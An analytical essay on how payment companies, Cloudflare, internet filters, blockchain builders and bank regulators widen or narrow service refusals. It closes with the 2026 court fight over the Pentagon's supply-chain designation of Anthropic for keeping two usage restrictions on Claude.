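In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies, asking them to stop processing payments for shops that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Within days Valve, which owns the large PC games shop Steam, removed hundreds of titles. It also banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers.

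Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them. It feared losing its payment services and could not check thousands of pages in time. The campaign had objected to particular kinds of game, but Itch.io also hid adult works without sexual violence. It restored free adult works to search about a week later.

Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, despite a request, and that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. By these accounts, games could be restricted without anyone at Mastercard looking at them. The processors enforced a vague rule as they thought Mastercard would want, and the shops were even more cautious.

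### Cloudflare's three terminations

Cloudflare delivers websites and protects them from attacks, so a controversial site may go offline if Cloudflare drops it. The company stopped serving the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in August 2017, and the message board 8chan in August 2019 after a mass shooting in El Paso. It blocked Kiwi Farms in September 2022. After the Daily Stormer decision, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided someone shouldn't be on the internet. He also told them that nobody should have that power.

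On 31 August 2022 Prince and Cloudflare's head of public policy, Alissa Starzak, wrote that after each of the first two terminations, many more authoritarian governments asked Cloudflare to withdraw protection from human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification back to it. They concluded that a security service, like a telephone company, should not judge what its customers publish. Three days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life.

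This is unusually direct evidence that one refusal can invite demands for others. But Cloudflare did not publish a count of the demands or report that it had complied with them. It also has an interest in the argument, since it saves money and trouble if people accept that it should not judge its customers. It made three terminations in five years, among millions of customers, which is slow growth. Its stated grounds also became more specific, going from its chief executive's bad mood to an emergency threat to life.

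### Filters that stayed narrow

Since 2004, British internet providers have blocked web pages that contain images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, compiles the list of pages, and BT built the first blocking system, Cleanfeed. People who think narrow filters can stay narrow often cite this example. The images are illegal almost everywhere, trained analysts check each page, and after two decades the list still has the same purpose.

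That defence is fair, though the list has included some mistakes. In December 2008 the foundation blocked a Wikipedia page that showed an album cover with a naked girl on it. The block also prevented many British people from editing Wikipedia, and the foundation reversed it within days.

Filters built to block child abuse material were later used against other content. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use Cleanfeed to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Because the system already existed, it was hard for BT to argue that blocking was impractical. Courts later ordered blocks on shops selling counterfeit goods. In 2016 large platforms agreed to use their technique for recognising known abuse images on terrorist material as well. The British extensions came through published judgments that the companies could contest, and this kind of open expansion can be legitimate.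 Finland set a worse precedent in 2008, when its police added a website to their list of child abuse sites. The website's owner had criticised the filter and published addresses from the list.

On Ethereum, the relays that filtered transactions took most of their targets from OFAC's sanctions list instead of choosing their own. These relays' share of blocks fell while the sanctions were still in force.

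| Filter | Targets | Grounds | Who decided | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | one publisher, then a company that helped it | varied between firms | companies, some under political pressure | spread across hosting, payments and apps |
| Operation Choke Point | from fraudsters to lawful trades | from fraud to reputation | from prosecutors to cautious banks | banks and processors throughout |
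| Adult games | from certain themes to all adult works on one site | from content to brand damage | from card networks to processors and shops | from payments to shops |
| Cloudflare | three sites in five years | became more specific | the company throughout | unchanged |
| British child abuse list | unchanged | unchanged | the same charity | same list, but courts reused the equipment |
| Ethereum relays | followed OFAC's list | unchanged | OFAC, then each operator | some filtering moved to builders |

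These cases cannot show how often filters grow, because people study the ones that cause a scandal rather than the ones that keep to their original purpose. But the two filters whose grounds for blocking changed least relied on definitions that someone else had written, while those that widened relied on loose terms such as "reputation" and "brand". A rule against "harmful agent actions" would be closer to these loose terms. A list of known malware would be stricter, though its operator might still find new uses for the scanner.

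### Penalties for missing harm

Banks already have reason to overblock, because fraud usually costs them more than a mistaken refusal. Legal penalties give them more reason. In 2014 Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a Choke Point case. If a merchant's account earns a bank $1,000 a year, keeping it loses money on average once the yearly chance of such a penalty exceeds one in 1,200. If one merchant in 1,000 in a trade brought such a penalty each year, the bank would do better to close every account in that trade, even if the other 999 merchants were honest.

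This makes a filter too broad from the start and can also make it grow. Each new enforcement case gives compliance staff a reason to add a category. Removing a category exposes them to blame if something goes wrong, and few would expect credit if nothing did.

Higher penalties for AI-related fraud would push payment companies towards class bans in the same way, even if legislators wanted only careful monitoring. Requiring companies to compensate customers they wrongly refused would reduce the imbalance, but someone would have to decide which refusals were wrong.

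### Government pressure without an order

An official can often get a service cut off by asking. Lieberman could not order Tableau to do anything, and the FDIC achieved its aim partly through examiners' ratings. Neither published an order that the affected customer could appeal. Daly thinks it would have been extremely difficult to sue the US government over WikiLeaks because its influence was so informal, and impossible to sue the companies for violating free speech because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

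Informal pressure is also hard to investigate later. After payday lenders sued the FDIC, *Review of FDIC Supervisory Approach* (2020) examined the agency's conduct and ended with "an unclear understanding" of what the agency's policy towards banks serving those lenders had been.

American courts have since made such pressure riskier for officials. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff, Tom Dart, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court ruled that Dart's letter was an unconstitutional threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Customers still have to prove that an official made a threat, which is hard if the company gave in out of fear before receiving one. The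 rulings protect speech, so they would do little for someone whose agent was blocked when it was only trying to buy something.

### The most cautious firm

A card payment needs several companies to agree, including a processor, a card network and at least two banks, so campaigners can block it by persuading any one of them. Customers are therefore limited by the rules of whichever company gives in most easily. If five companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in to a campaign, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

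On Ethereum, by contrast, a payment needs only one builder to accept it. If five builders each had the same 20 per cent chance of refusing a payment and decided independently, the chance of all five refusing would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. In practice, companies watch one another and face the same regulators, so their decisions aren't independent. The comparison still helps explain why one willing builder could keep Tornado Cash payments moving, while neither Steam nor itch.io could rely on one willing bank.

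An AI agent's task is like a card payment in that several companies must each let it through. A filter at the model company, cloud, delivery network or bank can stop it. Adding an alternative at one layer, such as a second cloud provider, doesn't help if the bank refuses.

Firms that seem overcautious are sometimes pursuing a political strategy. The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) reports that a payment processors' trade association warned congressional staff that its members would "start cutting off things liberals like, like birth control" if Choke Point, an anti-fraud programme that threatened their income, went ahead. They would have overblocked deliberately, to turn Democrats against the programme. A subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase had already refused to handle payments for a condom start-up, and the programme's opponents publicised the case. Some of the overblocking that critics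 attribute to a filter may therefore come from companies that want to discredit it.

### Commercial self-interest

Companies can cite security as a respectable reason to refuse agents that threaten their income, as the disputes over bank accounts, advertisements and shopping assistants show. Blockchain companies have a less familiar incentive, because they can profit from enforcement itself.

When a stablecoin issuer freezes an address, it sends a transaction that has to enter a block like any other. If the owner of the address learns of the freeze in time, both sides can bid to have their transaction placed first, and the block producer collects the money. Wu and colleagues document a shift from public bidding to private deals with block producers. In their model, heavier penalties for failing to freeze funds make the issuer bid more, which raises block producers' income and eventually gives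 the issuer reason to buy a block-building company.

One company could then decide which tokens to freeze and also which transactions enter many of Ethereum's blocks. Its narrow power over tokens would have spread to block building without a government order. This is still a model's prediction. The same researchers found only nine large last-minute escapes, so the bidding is not yet a large business.

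BNB Smart Chain, a rival to Ethereum, admits only approved builders. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two of them, 48Club and Blockrazor, produced over 87 per cent of blocks and took about 90 per cent of the profits from arranging transactions. From May 2025, they also began making trades that independent traders had previously made. The study measured profits, not refused payments, so it doesn't show that either firm censors anyone. It also found a similar concentration on Ethereum, where the top two builders' share is 85 to 90 per cent. But a new builder can join Ethereum without permission, while on BNB Smart Chain it needs approval first. Registries of approved AI agents could create a similar barrier.

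### Fair access to banking

American regulators have been trying to reverse part of this growth. In January 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finalised a rule that would have made the largest banks judge customers individually instead of excluding whole lawful industries. The OCC's new leadership suspended the rule two weeks later.

President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025 revived the idea. It cited Operation Chokepoint as an abuse and directed bank regulators to stop using reputation risk to criticise banks, and to find and penalise banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Its definition of such refusals covers other financial companies too, but the regulators it directed mainly supervise banks. The order therefore offers little direct help to a games shop whose problem is a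 card network's brand rule.

In June 2026 the agencies removed more references to reputation risk from their joint documents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026). In August two of them also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). That should make it harder to repeat the pressure over refund loans. It may also weaken action against fraud, because a bank that earns good fees from a dishonest processor can look financially healthy while the processor's victims lose money.

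In October the OCC accused the biggest banks themselves of having policies that repeatedly "disadvantaged" customers because of their ideological views, according to Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk*. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and insisted that reputation risk is real. A bank does depend on its depositors' confidence, and some may leave if it serves a notorious client.

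Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that most account closures result from government rules and pressure, which the state could remove without telling banks whom to serve. Capture is also a risk, because a regulator who can punish a bank for political refusals can choose which refusals to investigate. Trump has complained that JPMorgan and Bank of America turned him away.

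None of this would stop a bank from refusing all AI agents. The order protects customers from discrimination over their beliefs or lawful business, and a ban on all agents applies to conservatives and liberals alike. A company that develops agents might have a claim if a bank closed the company's account for political reasons, but its users could not invoke the order to make a bank accept their agents.

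### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Model companies also filter, through both their usage policies and their classifiers. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions from its policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

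The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude or block a forbidden use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, replied that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department.

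At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. A disagreement over two clauses in one customer's contract now affected much of Anthropic's business.

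Hegseth relied on two laws, which led to two court cases. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on a lack of trust. At a May hearing in the other case, the government's lawyer had pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

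On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to disable Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the legal definition depends only on the company's actions.

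The judges also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

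The Pentagon reasonably wants to avoid depending on a supplier that might refuse to support an operation, and even the California court agreed that it may choose its AI vendor. But every developer of advanced models trains new versions, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to all of them. A government that can label a supplier a security risk for keeping a safety restriction can discourage filtering as effectively as other officials have encouraged it. A smaller company with one large government customer would find it especially hard to keep such a restriction.

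Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still pending in November, and the designation remains in force.
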